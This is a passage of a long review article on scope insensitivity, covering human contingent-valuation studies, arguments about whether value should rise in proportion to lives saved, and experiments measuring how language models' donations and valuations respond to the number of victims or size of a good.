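# Scope insensitivity in language models' valuations of lives, animals and goods

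## How people value larger numbers of lives and goods

Scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect, means that a valuation changes little or not at all when the quantity at stake changes greatly. Economists and psychologists first documented it in people, who sometimes say they would pay about the same to protect wildlife or prevent deaths even when the number of animals or deaths is ten times larger. Researchers now ask large language models the same kind of question. The tests, the vocabulary and most of the candidate explanations come from the human studies, which are decades older.

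The best-known case comes from research that Exxon funded after its tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. Exxon expected claims for harm to things that nobody buys, such as the survival of seabirds on a coast most Americans will never visit. Economists estimate such values by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price. Exxon paid a team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to test how accurate the method was. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes the experiment. The team told adults that migrating waterfowl were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked what their household would pay, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire netting. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds,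 another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group.

In a scope test like this one, researchers ask people to value different quantities of the same good and compare the answers. Each respondent saw only one quantity, which matters because people often answer differently when they judge several side by side. William Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass, but it failed. An expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration discussed the bird study in its 1993 report and required any survey of this kind to pass a scope test on independent samples.

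The data behind the three averages are fairly rough. The team collected 1,205 questionnaires, each taking ten to twelve minutes, from shoppers in two Georgia malls and excluded 29 per cent of the answers. Most of the excluded shoppers had named no figure or had written zero in protest at the question, and a few dozen had named sums that looked absurd for their income or distorted the statistics. The remaining answers still varied widely, with standard deviations of $132 to $187 around averages near $80. Neither of the two distribution tests that the team ran found a difference between the three groups.

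### Elasticity and the shape of a response

Elasticity expresses the result as one number. It is the percentage change in value for a one per cent change in quantity, and between two quantities it works out as

elasticity = ln(V₂ / V₁) ÷ ln(Q₂ / Q₁),

where V is the value and Q the quantity. An elasticity of 1 means that value rises in proportion, and 0 means that it does not rise at all. For the birds, payment went from $80 to $88 while the number saved went up a hundredfold, so the elasticity is 0.095 ÷ 4.605, or about 0.02. Proportional payment would have taken the $80 to $8,000. The scatter leaves some room around the estimate, but not much: a rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the upper limit near 0.1.

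Popular accounts often cite a study of drinking water alongside the bird study because it concerns human deaths. According to *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, willingness to pay rose only from $3.78 to $15.23 when the risk from chlorinated water rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 annual deaths per 1,000 people. Those figures give an elasticity of about 0.22 (1.39 ÷ 6.41, the natural logs of the payment and risk ratios).

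The factor of 600 is probably a mistake. *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (Carson and Mitchell, 2000), the fuller account by the economists who ran the study, gives the smallest risk reduction as 0.04 deaths a year, not 0.004, and states deaths per 100,000 people. An increase from 0.04 to 2.43 is a factor of about 61, so the same two payments give an elasticity of 1.39 ÷ 4.11, or about 0.34.

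Their survey also differed from a shopping-mall questionnaire in that interviewers spent half an hour in person with each of 237 residents of Herrin, a town of about ten thousand in southern Illinois. They explained trihalomethanes, weakly carcinogenic by-products of chlorination that a carbon filter can remove. A "risk ladder" compared the danger with familiar ones, and the interviewers also expressed it in cigarettes. A reduction of 2.43 deaths per 100,000 was like going from 65 cigarettes in a lifetime to 11. Each resident then valued three reductions, either from a low set (up to 1.33 deaths per 100,000) or from a high one (2.43 to 8.93).

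Residents offered more for larger reductions in risk. 87 per cent of them would pay nothing for the smallest reduction in the low set, compared with 58 per cent for the smallest in the high set. Carson and Mitchell fitted a straight line to the logarithm of payment against the logarithm of risk. Its slope, which is the elasticity, was between 0.36 and 0.63, depending on how they treated a few confused answers and whether they allowed for a reduction's rank within its set of three. Residents offered over 40 per cent more for the largest reduction on their list than its size alone would predict. The $3.78 and $15.23 figures are both for the smallest reduction in a set, which is why comparing them gives an elasticity near the bottom of the range.

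The LessWrong essay cites Carson and Mitchell (1995) for the payments and presents these as proof that people neglect scope even when lives are at stake. That paper, *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, reports a test that rejects insensitivity to scope. The two positions are compatible because payment rose reliably with the risk, which is what the economists tested for, but by far less than the risk did, which is the essay's criticism.

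A single elasticity cannot describe every response, because elasticity can change as the quantity grows. On a graph of value against the number of lives or birds, a proportional response is a straight line from the origin. A power curve rises steeply at first and then more slowly, but never stops rising, and each doubling of the quantity multiplies the value by the same factor. A logarithmic curve flattens more, because each doubling only adds a fixed amount. A flat response is a horizontal line, and a capped response rises for a while and then becomes horizontal.

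| Shape | Formula | Value of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 birds | Elasticity at each tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | V = aN | $10, $100, $1,000, $10,000 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Power curve, exponent 0.5 | V = aNᵇ | $10, $32, $100, $316 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Logarithmic | V = a + c ln N | $10, $20, $30, $40 | 0.30, 0.18, 0.12 |
| Flat | V = a | $10, $10, $10, $10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Capped at $100 | V = aN up to a limit | $10, $100, $100, $100 | 1, 0, 0 |

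The elasticity of a logarithmic response is c ÷ V, so it shrinks as the value grows. A power curve and a logarithm fit any two points equally well, so an experimenter needs at least three quantities, spread over several powers of ten, and little noise to tell them apart. The bird survey covered a wide enough range, but its answers were too noisy to show much about which kind of nearly flat curve they follow, though they can rule out a proportional response.

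### When the quantity is human lives

Most psychologists who study how people value lives do not ask participants for a price. The finding that has most influenced later research is psychophysical numbing, the tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic, Johnson and Friedrich demonstrated it in 1997. According to *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015), their participants compared aid to refugee camps of different sizes and judged that saving 4,500 lives did more good in a camp of 11,000 people than in a camp of 250,000. The same researchers also asked about medical funding. According to the LessWrong essay, people thought a cure would have to save many more lives to be worth the money if the disease killed 290,000 people a year than if it killed 15,000 or 160,000.

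Scope insensitivity has to be inferred from these two questions, because neither asked people to value different numbers of lives saved. In the refugee question, the number of lives saved stayed at 4,500 and only the size of the camp changed. In the medical question, the disease's death toll changed, and people answered with the number of lives a cure had to save. Suppose, for example, that concern for N people at risk follows a power curve with an exponent of 0.5. Rescuing 4,500 out of 11,000 people lowers concern from about 105 to 81, a drop of 24. Rescuing 4,500 out of 250,000 lowers it from 500 to about 495.5, a drop of 4.5. The same rescue then seems worth about five times as much in the small camp. Dickert and colleagues write the curve as R = X × Nᵇ, where R is the response, X is the response to one victim and b is between 0 and 1. They compare it to the way perceived brightness or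 loudness grows more slowly than the physical stimulus. The LessWrong essay describes the same experiments with a logarithm, which also fits the refugee judgments.

These results also fit a simpler explanation, that people judge by the percentage saved. The aid would save 41 per cent of residents in the small camp and 2 per cent in the large one, and people can easily judge a percentage as good or bad, but not a count on its own. Dickert and colleagues tested this with 41 participants in Vienna. They showed them graphs in which food aid rose in proportion to the number of hungry villagers, followed a curve, or fell as the number grew. Most participants chose the proportional line (the reported test statistic implies 31, against 10 for the curve), and nobody wanted aid to fall. The participants then chose between a project that would feed 102 of 115 starving people and one that would feed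 105 of 247. About two thirds preferred the first, giving up three lives for the better percentage. The sample and the difference in lives were both small, but the participants' choices departed from the rule they had endorsed, and a language model may similarly endorse a principle in one answer and depart from it in another.

The response can also fall as the number of victims grows, a pattern researchers call compassion fade. According to Dickert and colleagues' summary of experiments that Västfjäll, Slovic, Mayorga and Peters published in 2014, participants' compassion for children in need began to decline as soon as there was more than one child. A falling curve has a negative elasticity and fits none of the rows in the table above. The decline starts at numbers anyone can picture, so difficulty with large numbers can't be the whole explanation.

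Compassion fade is closely related to the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more to one described person than to a group described by statistics. Because the description changes along with the number of victims, the identifiable victim effect cannot by itself show that the number matters. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found in 2007 that adding background statistics to the story of one victim lowered donations to that victim. Telling people about the bias also lowered donations to the victim, but did not raise donations to statistical victims.

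Disaster aid shows a similar but less clear pattern. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and drew over $3 billion in aid, while the floods in Pakistan that year affected about 20 million and drew $2.2 billion, roughly a tenth as much per person. Dickert and colleagues, who give these figures, caution that they may not show how donors valued lives, because aid may have been easier to deliver or more effective in one country than in the other.

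### Pictures and duties

Two accounts dominate the discussion of why payments stay about the same as the numbers grow, and both go back largely to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. One is judgment by prototype. Someone who reads about the oil ponds pictures one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, feels something, and turns that feeling into a sum of money. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. The number may add a little feeling, but it does not multiply the feeling the picture produces. If this account is right, the payment should depend heavily on the image and very little on the number.

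The other explanation is the purchase of moral satisfaction. People pay until they feel they have done their share, so the amount depends more on their character and wealth than on the birds. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch supported this explanation with a 1992 telephone survey, which Carson (1997) describes in a critical review, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. They asked one group what they would pay for a broad package of environmental services, another for disaster preparedness alone, and a third for rescue equipment and personnel alone. The averages were $136, $152 and $123, with 66 to 78 people in each group. When the first group divided up its total, it allotted $14 to rescue equipment and personnel, compared with the $123 the third group would pay for them alone.

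Carson has two objections to the evidence. First, the people who heard about environmental services had little reason to think the package included disaster preparedness, so the first two groups may not have been valuing a whole and one of its parts. Second, standard theory predicts that an item is worth less to people who have just paid for other things, which would account for at least some of the drop to $14. He adds that an economist need not care about the motive, because if people would pay $80 for a warm feeling, the programme is worth $80 to them.

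A scope test cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict that payments will barely rise with quantity. Comparing payments across causes could help. If people buy a standard amount of satisfaction, they should pay similar amounts whatever the cause, but if their payments depend on an image, the amounts should vary with that image. Carson cites published surveys with a very wide spread, from 65 cents for a plan to let Florida anglers catch more pompano to about $5,000 for an arthritis treatment. This refutes the claim that people name the same figure for anything, but it is weaker evidence against moral satisfaction in the cases where psychologists invoke it, because anglers and arthritis patients stand to benefit themselves. The spread is narrower among the programmes in his list that serve the general public, from $275 for a very large improvement in national water quality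 to nearly $700 for several national environmental programmes together.

### The economists' reply

Richard Carson, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, led the defence of contingent valuation. He concedes that surveys can produce insensitivity to scope, but argues that competent design, pretesting and interviewing can generally avoid it, and that the critics had relied on a handful of poor studies. Two of those critics, Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, had written in 1994 that they knew of no comparable tests by the method's supporters. Carson counted over 30 tests on independent samples.

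Much of his argument concerns what respondents believe they are buying. They may take a small, badly described item as a symbol of a large one, or doubt that a very ambitious programme will deliver and so value it less. They may also reject the researcher's premise. Suppose one group hears that buying a habitat will protect five endangered species and another hears that it will protect two of the five. Members of the second group can reason that the habitat shelters all five anyway, and so offer the same money. In each case, respondents have the same good in mind even though the stated numbers differ. The bird survey has a similar problem, since it also told people that the covers would save "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, all of which sound small.

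Kahneman reported in the 1980s that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in one small district. Carson reads the amounts off Kahneman's graph, puts the difference at about 50 per cent, and notes that nobody ever published a statistical test of it. Another Exxon-funded study asked about three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres and found no significant difference in payment, using a test that ignores the order of the sizes. Carson and his colleague Nicholas Flores reanalysed the data with acreage as a quantity and found that payment rose significantly, roughly in proportion to size. But the largest area is less than twice the size of the smallest, and the three are real places that differ in more than acreage.

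In a wider comparison from the same study, people offered $28.54 on average to protect the Selway-Bitterroot wilderness, which holds about a tenth of the total acreage, and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas. That difference easily passes a scope test. The LessWrong essay, citing a different analysis, says that people would pay only 28 per cent more for the 57 areas than for a single one, whereas the increase in Carson's figures is 176 per cent. The elasticity in Carson's figures depends heavily on what is counted, at about 0.44 for acres and 0.25 for the number of areas.

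Carson finds weaker evidence of sensitivity in the bird study. After trimming the extreme answers, he finds that the percentage of birds saved has a statistically significant effect, but the fitted payment rises only from about $47 for the smallest programme to $64 for the largest, an elasticity of around 0.07. He says that anyone who trusts a quick mall survey should probably count the study as evidence of insensitivity. Schkade and Payne had repeated the questionnaire with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The median answer rose from $25 to $30 to $50 as the programme grew, an elasticity of 0.15, and Carson's reanalysis again finds a significant trend that the original test did not detect.

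The reply refutes the claim that people cannot respond to quantity at all, but it does not establish how strongly they respond. Carson says explicitly that a scope test concerns only direction. Economic theory predicts that more of a good thing is worth at least as much as less of it, and he argues that stricter tests, which specify how much more, rest on assumptions that rarely hold for public goods. Whether a weak response is a mistake is therefore a separate question. But a survey with a large enough sample can pass with an elasticity of 0.07, and a reader who hears that contingent valuation "passes scope tests" may easily imagine something closer to 1. The Herrin figures are among the highest of those that span a tenfold range or more, and they come from long interviews with visual aids.

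Economists struggled to show even that values rise with scope. Kevin Boyle, an economist who worked on the bird survey, described this as still a difficult task in his foreword to the 2010 edition of the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues. Many economists had by then moved to choice experiments, where respondents see different levels of damage together and pick among priced alternatives, as shoppers do. Boyle cites one comparison in which a choice experiment was more sensitive to scope than a parallel contingent-valuation survey, but also evidence that choice experiments may exaggerate what people would really pay by more than contingent valuation does.

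## When value should rise in proportion to quantity

Valuations can reasonably level off as the quantity grows. Most people can paddle only one kayak at a time, so someone who would pay no more for ten kayaks than for five has probably made no error. It is much harder to defend giving up no more to save 10,000 people than to save 100. Judging whether a language model's answers are insensitive therefore requires a view of how steeply they should rise, which depends on both the good and the question.

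### Equal lives and threatened groups

The simplest standard for valuing human lives is linear. Slovic (2023), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, first published in 2007, reasons that if every life has equal value, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. Dickert and colleagues write the same rule as R = X × N, their power curve with an exponent of 1.

Treating people equally is not quite enough to make value rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. A rule that values N lives at the square root of N also treats everyone alike, since it makes no difference who the N people are. Proportionality also requires the assumption that the value of saving one person does not depend on how many others survive. Without it, the total can depend on how the rescues are grouped. Under the square-root rule, one rescue of 100 people is worth 10, but two rescues of 50 people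 are together worth 14.1, although the same 100 people survive.

In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson shows how easily the way people group deaths can change. When 155 people died in a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Few people would say the same of the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010, because they think of those deaths as hundreds of separate events. But if a higher speed limit caused 155 extra road deaths, it would be natural to count them as a single outcome. If the badness of deaths rises in proportion to their number, the total is the same however they are grouped.

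Another argument for valuing lives in proportion to their number goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) summarise his argument that a planner should maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, as if choosing without knowing which person they will turn out to be. Suppose a million people are dying and the planner is equally likely to be any of them. Saving 10,000 gives the planner a 1 per cent chance of survival, and saving 20,000 gives 2 per cent. Each extra rescue adds one chance in a million, whether it is the first or the last.

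Value may need to rise faster than in proportion to the number of lives when a whole group is in danger. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) argues that lives become more valuable to protect near the point where further deaths would end a group or a species. In Dickert and colleagues' version, the response to N people at risk is X × N up to a threshold T and X × Nᵇ beyond it, with b greater than 1. This formula is better read as a sketch of the idea than taken literally, because it jumps at the threshold. If T is 100 and b is 1.5, the response is 100X for 100 people at risk and about 1,015X for 101.

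The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, compares 200 certain deaths, an even chance of 400 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. All three have an expected toll of 200. Sunstein would deal with the last risk first, because losing about two thirds of the US population would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people.

But giving extra weight to large losses can conflict with fairness. In one of Stefánsson's examples, Ann dies for certain under one option, while under the other Ann and Bob each have an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one under both options. Sharing the risk seems fairer, but it brings a 25 per cent chance that both die, so anyone who thinks two deaths are more than twice as bad as one has a reason to let Ann die.

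It also matters whether people care about the individuals or the group. For someone who minds the suffering of each bird, saving 200,000 birds is worth a hundred times as much as saving 2,000. Someone who only wants the species to survive may see no difference between the two, since even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the population, according to the bird survey. Dickert and colleagues allow a similar defence of people who preferred to save 4,500 refugees in the smaller camp, if those people thought so many deaths would threaten the camp's survival.

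The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the good of saving one person cannot be added to the good of saving another, and that someone who can rescue either one person or fifty should flip a coin. Anyone who calls it a mistake to value fifty lives no more than one has to assume that Taurek was wrong.

### The case for diminishing value

Economists expect each extra unit of most goods to add less value than the one before, which they call diminishing marginal value. This makes sense for things people use themselves. A first kayak gets its owner onto the water, a second lets a friend come along, and a tenth would probably sit unused. Slovic recalls first seeing the curve that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had drawn for gains and losses in general. He ran to Tversky and told him it was terrible, because it meant that a life would lose its value once others were also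 at risk.

Each extra kayak is worth less when they all go to one owner, who has less use for each one. If ten people each want a kayak and each get one, the tenth kayak does about as much good as the first. Saving lives is like the second case because each benefit goes to a different person. When a vaccine saves 10,000 people, each of them benefits as much as if it had saved only that person.

A better argument for a curve is that deaths affect other people. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they each take a different aircraft, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, they have a 75 per cent chance of all surviving and a 25 per cent chance of all dying, which would leave nobody in the family to grieve. The expected number of deaths is one either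 way. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together, and a family that agrees treats four deaths as less than four times as bad as one.

This is convincing for a family, but it does not extend to large numbers of strangers, because a hundred thousand strangers leave behind roughly a thousand times as many mourners as a hundred do. Effects on others can also make the harm grow faster than the number of deaths. Stefánsson describes a remote village that would struggle to replace its only two doctors, where losing both is much more than twice as bad as losing one. Grief and medical care are good reasons to value lives out of proportion to their number, but respondents can only allow for them if the question gives enough detail.

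Nobody can consistently hold that the lives themselves matter less and less both as more people are saved and as more die. Suppose that 600 people are at risk and each extra life saved is worth less than the one before. The first death reduces the number saved from 600 to 599, so it loses only the least valuable rescue, while the last death loses the most valuable one. Each extra death is therefore worse than the one before.

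In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman found that people's choices about saving lives depended on how the options were described. They asked about a disease that would kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 people dying, 78 per cent chose the gamble. Valuing lives in proportion to their number avoids this inconsistency because every life saved or lost counts the same.

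Public preferences give some support to a curve on which each additional death counts for less. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results, and 13 show what they call catastrophe acceptance, which means that people prefer a small chance of many deaths to a larger chance of fewer when the expected toll is the same. A power curve with an exponent below 1 implies this preference, as does a logarithm. With an exponent of 0.5, 100 certain deaths are as bad as a 10 per cent chance of 10,000, although the gamble has ten times the expected toll. One study of road accidents estimated an exponent of 0.84, which is closer to proportional.

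But people can choose the more catastrophic option without thinking that extra deaths matter less. In an experiment by Keller and Sarin, participants had enough serum to give 100 islanders a small dose each, which would cut everyone's risk of death from 15 to 10 per cent. Alternatively, they could give the 50 northerners double doses, cutting their risk to 5 per cent, and give the southerners none. Ten deaths were expected under either plan. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. That choice counts as catastrophe acceptance because the number of deaths varies slightly more under equal doses, but participants' choices matched their judgments of fairness almost perfectly.

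### Valuing an outcome and paying towards it

This doesn't settle how much a person should pay. Suppose that $5 treats one sick child, and a donor decides to give $5. Her gift treats one child whether 100 are ill or a million. The situation is far worse if a million are ill, but her $5 does no more good, so she has no new reason to give more.

Now suppose that a programme will treat every sick child if she pays and none if she does not. Her payment buys 100 treatments in one case and a million in the other, so she has reason to pay more for the larger programme. If a treated child is worth $5 to her and she has $1,000 to spare, the figures are:

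| Children ill | Children treated by a $5 gift | Value to her of treating them all | The most she can pay for the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $500 | $500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | $5 million | $1,000 |

Between the first row and the last, the value has an elasticity of 1. The donor's payment only doubles while the number of children rises ten-thousandfold, an elasticity of 0.075 (0.69 ÷ 9.21). She values every child equally, yet her elasticity is almost the same as the one Carson's reanalysis found for the bird survey. A tight budget probably doesn't explain the bird result, however. Half the shoppers in each group offered $25 or less, and most of them could presumably have paid a few dollars more for a hundred times as many birds.

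Commenters on the LessWrong essay suggest other defences of a flat payment. One is that a larger disaster attracts more donors. If a hundred times as many people hear about 200,000 dying birds as about 2,000, each can give $80 and the total still rises in proportion. A similar defence is that people offer their fair share of what everyone together should pay.

Doubt can also give donors a reason to pay no more for a larger quantity. Suppose a donor thinks a plan to save 2,000 birds has a 90 per cent chance of success and a plan to save 200,000 birds has a 0.9 per cent chance. She expects either plan to save 1,800 birds, so she has no reason to pay more for the second. Another reader might have similar doubts about the refugee camps. If nobody knows to within 2 per cent how many refugees would survive without aid, the uncertainty is 220 people in the camp of 11,000 and 5,000 people in the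 camp of 250,000. In the larger camp, that is more than the 4,500 lives the aid is supposed to save.

The cost of helping people need not rise with the number helped. Dickert and colleagues give the example of a well, which does more good per dollar if more people drink from it. If a well for 100 villagers costs the same to dig as one for 1,000, a donor might reasonably give the same amount towards either, while agreeing that the second does ten times as much good.

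A flat payment can be rational for these reasons, but people who offer one may not have reasoned this way. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments. The results generally did not fit the ideas that people see the payment as a contribution, pay for the warm glow of giving or keep a fixed budget for certain goods. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994), in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, found more support for the contribution idea. A psychological model of altruism explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. The form of payment may therefore affect whether people think they are giving to a cause or buying a result.

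Leiter, at a natural-hazard research centre in Innsbruck, found in a scope test that willingness to pay rose in proportion to quantity once respondents' earlier experiences and attitudes were taken into account.

A language model has no household budget, so a budget can justify valuations that stay flat as quantity rises only if the prompt supplies one or the model is answering as a person with limited money would.

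### Conditions for a fair scope test

A scope test of lives is fair if someone who values every life equally would give answers that rise in proportion to the number of lives. This requires the effect of the choice to grow with that number. Asking what a programme that feeds every hungry person is worth, when 3,000 or 3 million people are hungry, meets this condition. Asking how much someone would donate to famine relief does not, because the same gift feeds the same number of people in either case. In the refugee question, only the size of the camp changed, so under the linear model the answer should stay the same.

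Respondents also have to believe that the effect grows with the quantity. They must understand the good, find the plan for providing it plausible and answer deliberately, according to a book by Kopp, Pommerehne and Schwarz quoted by one reader of the LessWrong essay.

Answers can rise in proportion to quantity only if the response scale has enough room. In donation experiments that give the participant $5, no answer can exceed $5. If the largest quantity is a hundred times the smallest, the participant can answer proportionally only by giving 5 cents or less for the smallest. Ratings from 1 to 10 have the same problem, since a participant who gives 8 to saving ten people has only two points left for saving a million. An experimenter can leave more room by asking how to spend a large public budget, or how many lives one programme would have to save to be as good as another.

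Finally, the question has to specify whether the birds will die if nobody pays, whether someone else will pay instead, and what happens to the people a programme does not save. The political scientist James Druckman tested the effect of this last detail in 2001 with the disease problem. He found that 68 per cent of participants chose the certain option when he described only the lives saved, compared with 23 per cent when he described only the deaths and 43 per cent when he gave both numbers for every outcome.

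## Donations and spending as the number affected rises

The most direct scope test of a language model is to ask it to name a sum of money. A contributor to the LessWrong forum ran an early, informal test of this kind on GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first versions of ChatGPT. The tester doubted that a model had preferences of its own to report, so the question was about a company's spending. It described a problem that affects X per cent of the company's staff, each of whom loses the equivalent of one working day a week, and asked what percentage of revenue the company might reasonably spend on solving it. The tester asked for a gut reaction in the form of a numerical range, and put each value of X in a separate chat.

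The suggested spending rose proportionally less than the share of staff affected, and GPT-3.5 gave exactly the same range for every share above 25 per cent. If each affected employee loses one day of a five-day week, a problem that affects a quarter of the staff takes up 5 per cent of the company's working time and one that affects everybody takes up 20 per cent, so the second should be worth about four times as much to solve. The answers also hardly changed when the tester made the harm five times larger by saying that the people affected could not work at all. Asking for reasoning first made the answers more erratic but no more sensitive to the size of the problem.

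When the tester asked all the questions in one chat, starting with the smallest X, the spending rose in proportion to X. Each question followed the earlier answers, and the sequence made it obvious which number was changing. GPT-3.5 could evidently scale a budget to the size of a problem when it had an earlier answer to work from. However, the test covers only one old model and a few wordings, and a model could base its answer on what companies typically spend on staff problems, without weighing the benefit.

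### Five dollars and up to three million children

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) is a much larger donation study, with 51,955 usable answers collected from 16 models in March and April 2026. The models came from nine developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as small open models and two base versions of Meta's Llama 3, which were trained only to predict text. Most of the ten experiments concern the identifiable victim effect, but two vary the number of victims.

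The task follows one that Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people in 2007. Raiyan told each model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any part of it, in whole dollars, to the charity Save the Children. In every experiment after the first, the model also had to play a participant in a behavioural economics study and answer "naturally and honestly as a person would".

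Raiyan ran each condition at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. He made only three runs per condition at 0, because a model gives nearly the same answer every time at that setting, and ten at 0.7, where the answers vary more.

Experiment 7 described 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children in Mali who faced severe hunger and might starve without assistance. Some prompts gave only the number, and others added a comparison, for example that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. Across 2,492 answers, the average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for three million. The elasticity between those two points is about −0.02 (−0.32 ÷ 14.9), compared with about 0.02 in the bird survey. The comparisons raised gifts a little at the two largest numbers but did not stop the decline.

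The number of children explained little of the variation in gifts. Raiyan's linear fit of the gift against the number of children explained 2 per cent of the variance, and a fit against the logarithm of that number explained 6 per cent. Models differed widely. For Llama 3 70B, whose gifts fell steeply, the fit explained 33 per cent of the variance. For IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B it explained none, a result Raiyan describes as total scale neglect.

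Temperature barely changed the overall average, which was $2.84 at 0 and $2.87 at 0.7. Raiyan takes this as a sign that the curve is stable, but two curves can have the same average and different slopes.

### One child and a group of eight

In Experiment 8 the money went towards medical treatment for either one malnourished child or eight. Raiyan varied the amount of detail given about them, from only their condition to a full description. The fully described single child might be Rokia, aged 7, who has large brown eyes, used to help her mother carry water from the village well and now weighs 28 pounds. The group version gives a name, an age and a few such details for each of the eight children.

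With full descriptions, the average gift was $3.598 for one child and $3.594 for eight. Raiyan calls this perfect quantity neglect. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 5 cents, so the true difference could be about 10 cents in either direction. That margin is probably too narrow, because the test treats repeated answers from the same model as independent.

Without identifying details, the gifts were $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight. This comparison gets less attention in the paper, but it is the better test of scope because neither description includes a story that could also affect the gift. Full descriptions raised gifts to the group by more than gifts to the single child, which closed the gap. Kogut and Ritov had found the opposite in people, for whom identifying details increased giving only when there was a single victim.

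### Reading the fall

The average gift in Experiment 7 did not rise with the number of victims, which contradicts Raiyan's description of the result as a concave response, where compassion keeps rising but each additional victim adds less than the one before. The fitted line slopes down against the logarithm of the number of victims, so it is convex when drawn against the number itself, steep at first and then flatter. The logarithm's better fit isn't evidence of a concave response either. On an ordinary scale from 1 to 3,000,000, the five smaller counts all lie within the first 4 per cent of the range, so the linear fit amounts to comparing three million with everything else. A logarithm spreads the counts out and would fit better for almost any trend that ran through all six.

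The $5 limit also leaves little room for donations to rise. The average for one child is $3.29, and even giving the full $5 for three million would produce an elasticity of only 0.03, so the experiment could not have shown a strong positive response. Some models had no room to give more in Experiment 1, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave $5 every time and Granite nearly always did. Granite's flat line in Experiment 7 may reflect the same tendency to give the maximum.

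But a ceiling can only hide a rise. It cannot produce a fall, and on average the models had $1.71 left to add.

A donor who values every child equally could also reasonably have given the same amount each time, since $5 buys the same amount of food however many children are hungry. In Raiyan's prompt, donations will relieve a food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, but the children described are in Mali. By that standard, Qwen3 was right to keep its gift flat, although Raiyan lists it as a case of total neglect, and the models whose gifts fell were wrong.

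This makes Experiment 7 closer to the refugee-camp question, where only the size of the camp changed, than to the bird survey. Raiyan's other label, psychophysical numbing, therefore fits the result well. Scope insensitivity still has to be inferred from the result, as in the human case.

In the version of Experiment 7 without a comparison, the single child is "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the groups have no names or ages. Some of the fall could therefore be due to the identifiable victim effect rather than the number of children.

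Other results suggest that identification is not the whole explanation. In Experiment 9, which varied only the description of a single child, giving a name, age, sex and home town brought an average gift of $3.27, about the same as a bare mention of a child. Giving the child's age alone raised gifts by 38 cents. In Experiment 7, if each count received about the same number of answers, the average gift was roughly $2.88 across the four middle counts and fell by another 50 cents at three million, though neither side of that comparison named a child. The 20-cent drop from one anonymous child to eight is further evidence that number alone has an effect.

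Another possible explanation is that Raiyan told the models to answer as a person would, and people's compassion fades as the number of victims rises. A model could have learned this pattern from descriptions of it or from charity appeals, and reproduced it as an accurate imitation of people. Every condition in Experiment 7 included this instruction, so the experiment cannot separate a model's own valuation from its prediction of a human participant's.

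Even with these caveats, the data show that a larger number of victims lowered the average gift when that number had no bearing on what the gift could do. The effect was small compared with the differences between models. The data do not show how any of these models would value saving three million children compared with saving one.

### Clean water in one watershed or a whole region

Measuring that kind of value requires the payment to buy a result that grows with the quantity. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, meet this condition with a contingent-valuation survey on water quality that Vossler and colleagues had already given to households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Respondents vote on a policy that would make rivers and lakes cleaner across a whole area and cost each household a fixed annual tax for five years.

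Alexander and Kling gave the survey to six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI. They told each model that it was advising a family of four with a stated income. They chose this role because an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake, whereas a person who offers less for such a policy may have limited attention or unusual tastes.

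Each policy covered the family's own watershed, another watershed of the same size elsewhere, or the full region, which contains the home and is roughly 25 times larger than either watershed. Water quality ranged from Level 1, a natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. A policy could improve every area by one level, or bring every area to Level 2 or better, or to Level 3 or better. With ten tax rates from $20 to $3,000, three incomes and ten repetitions, the design produced 16,200 votes.

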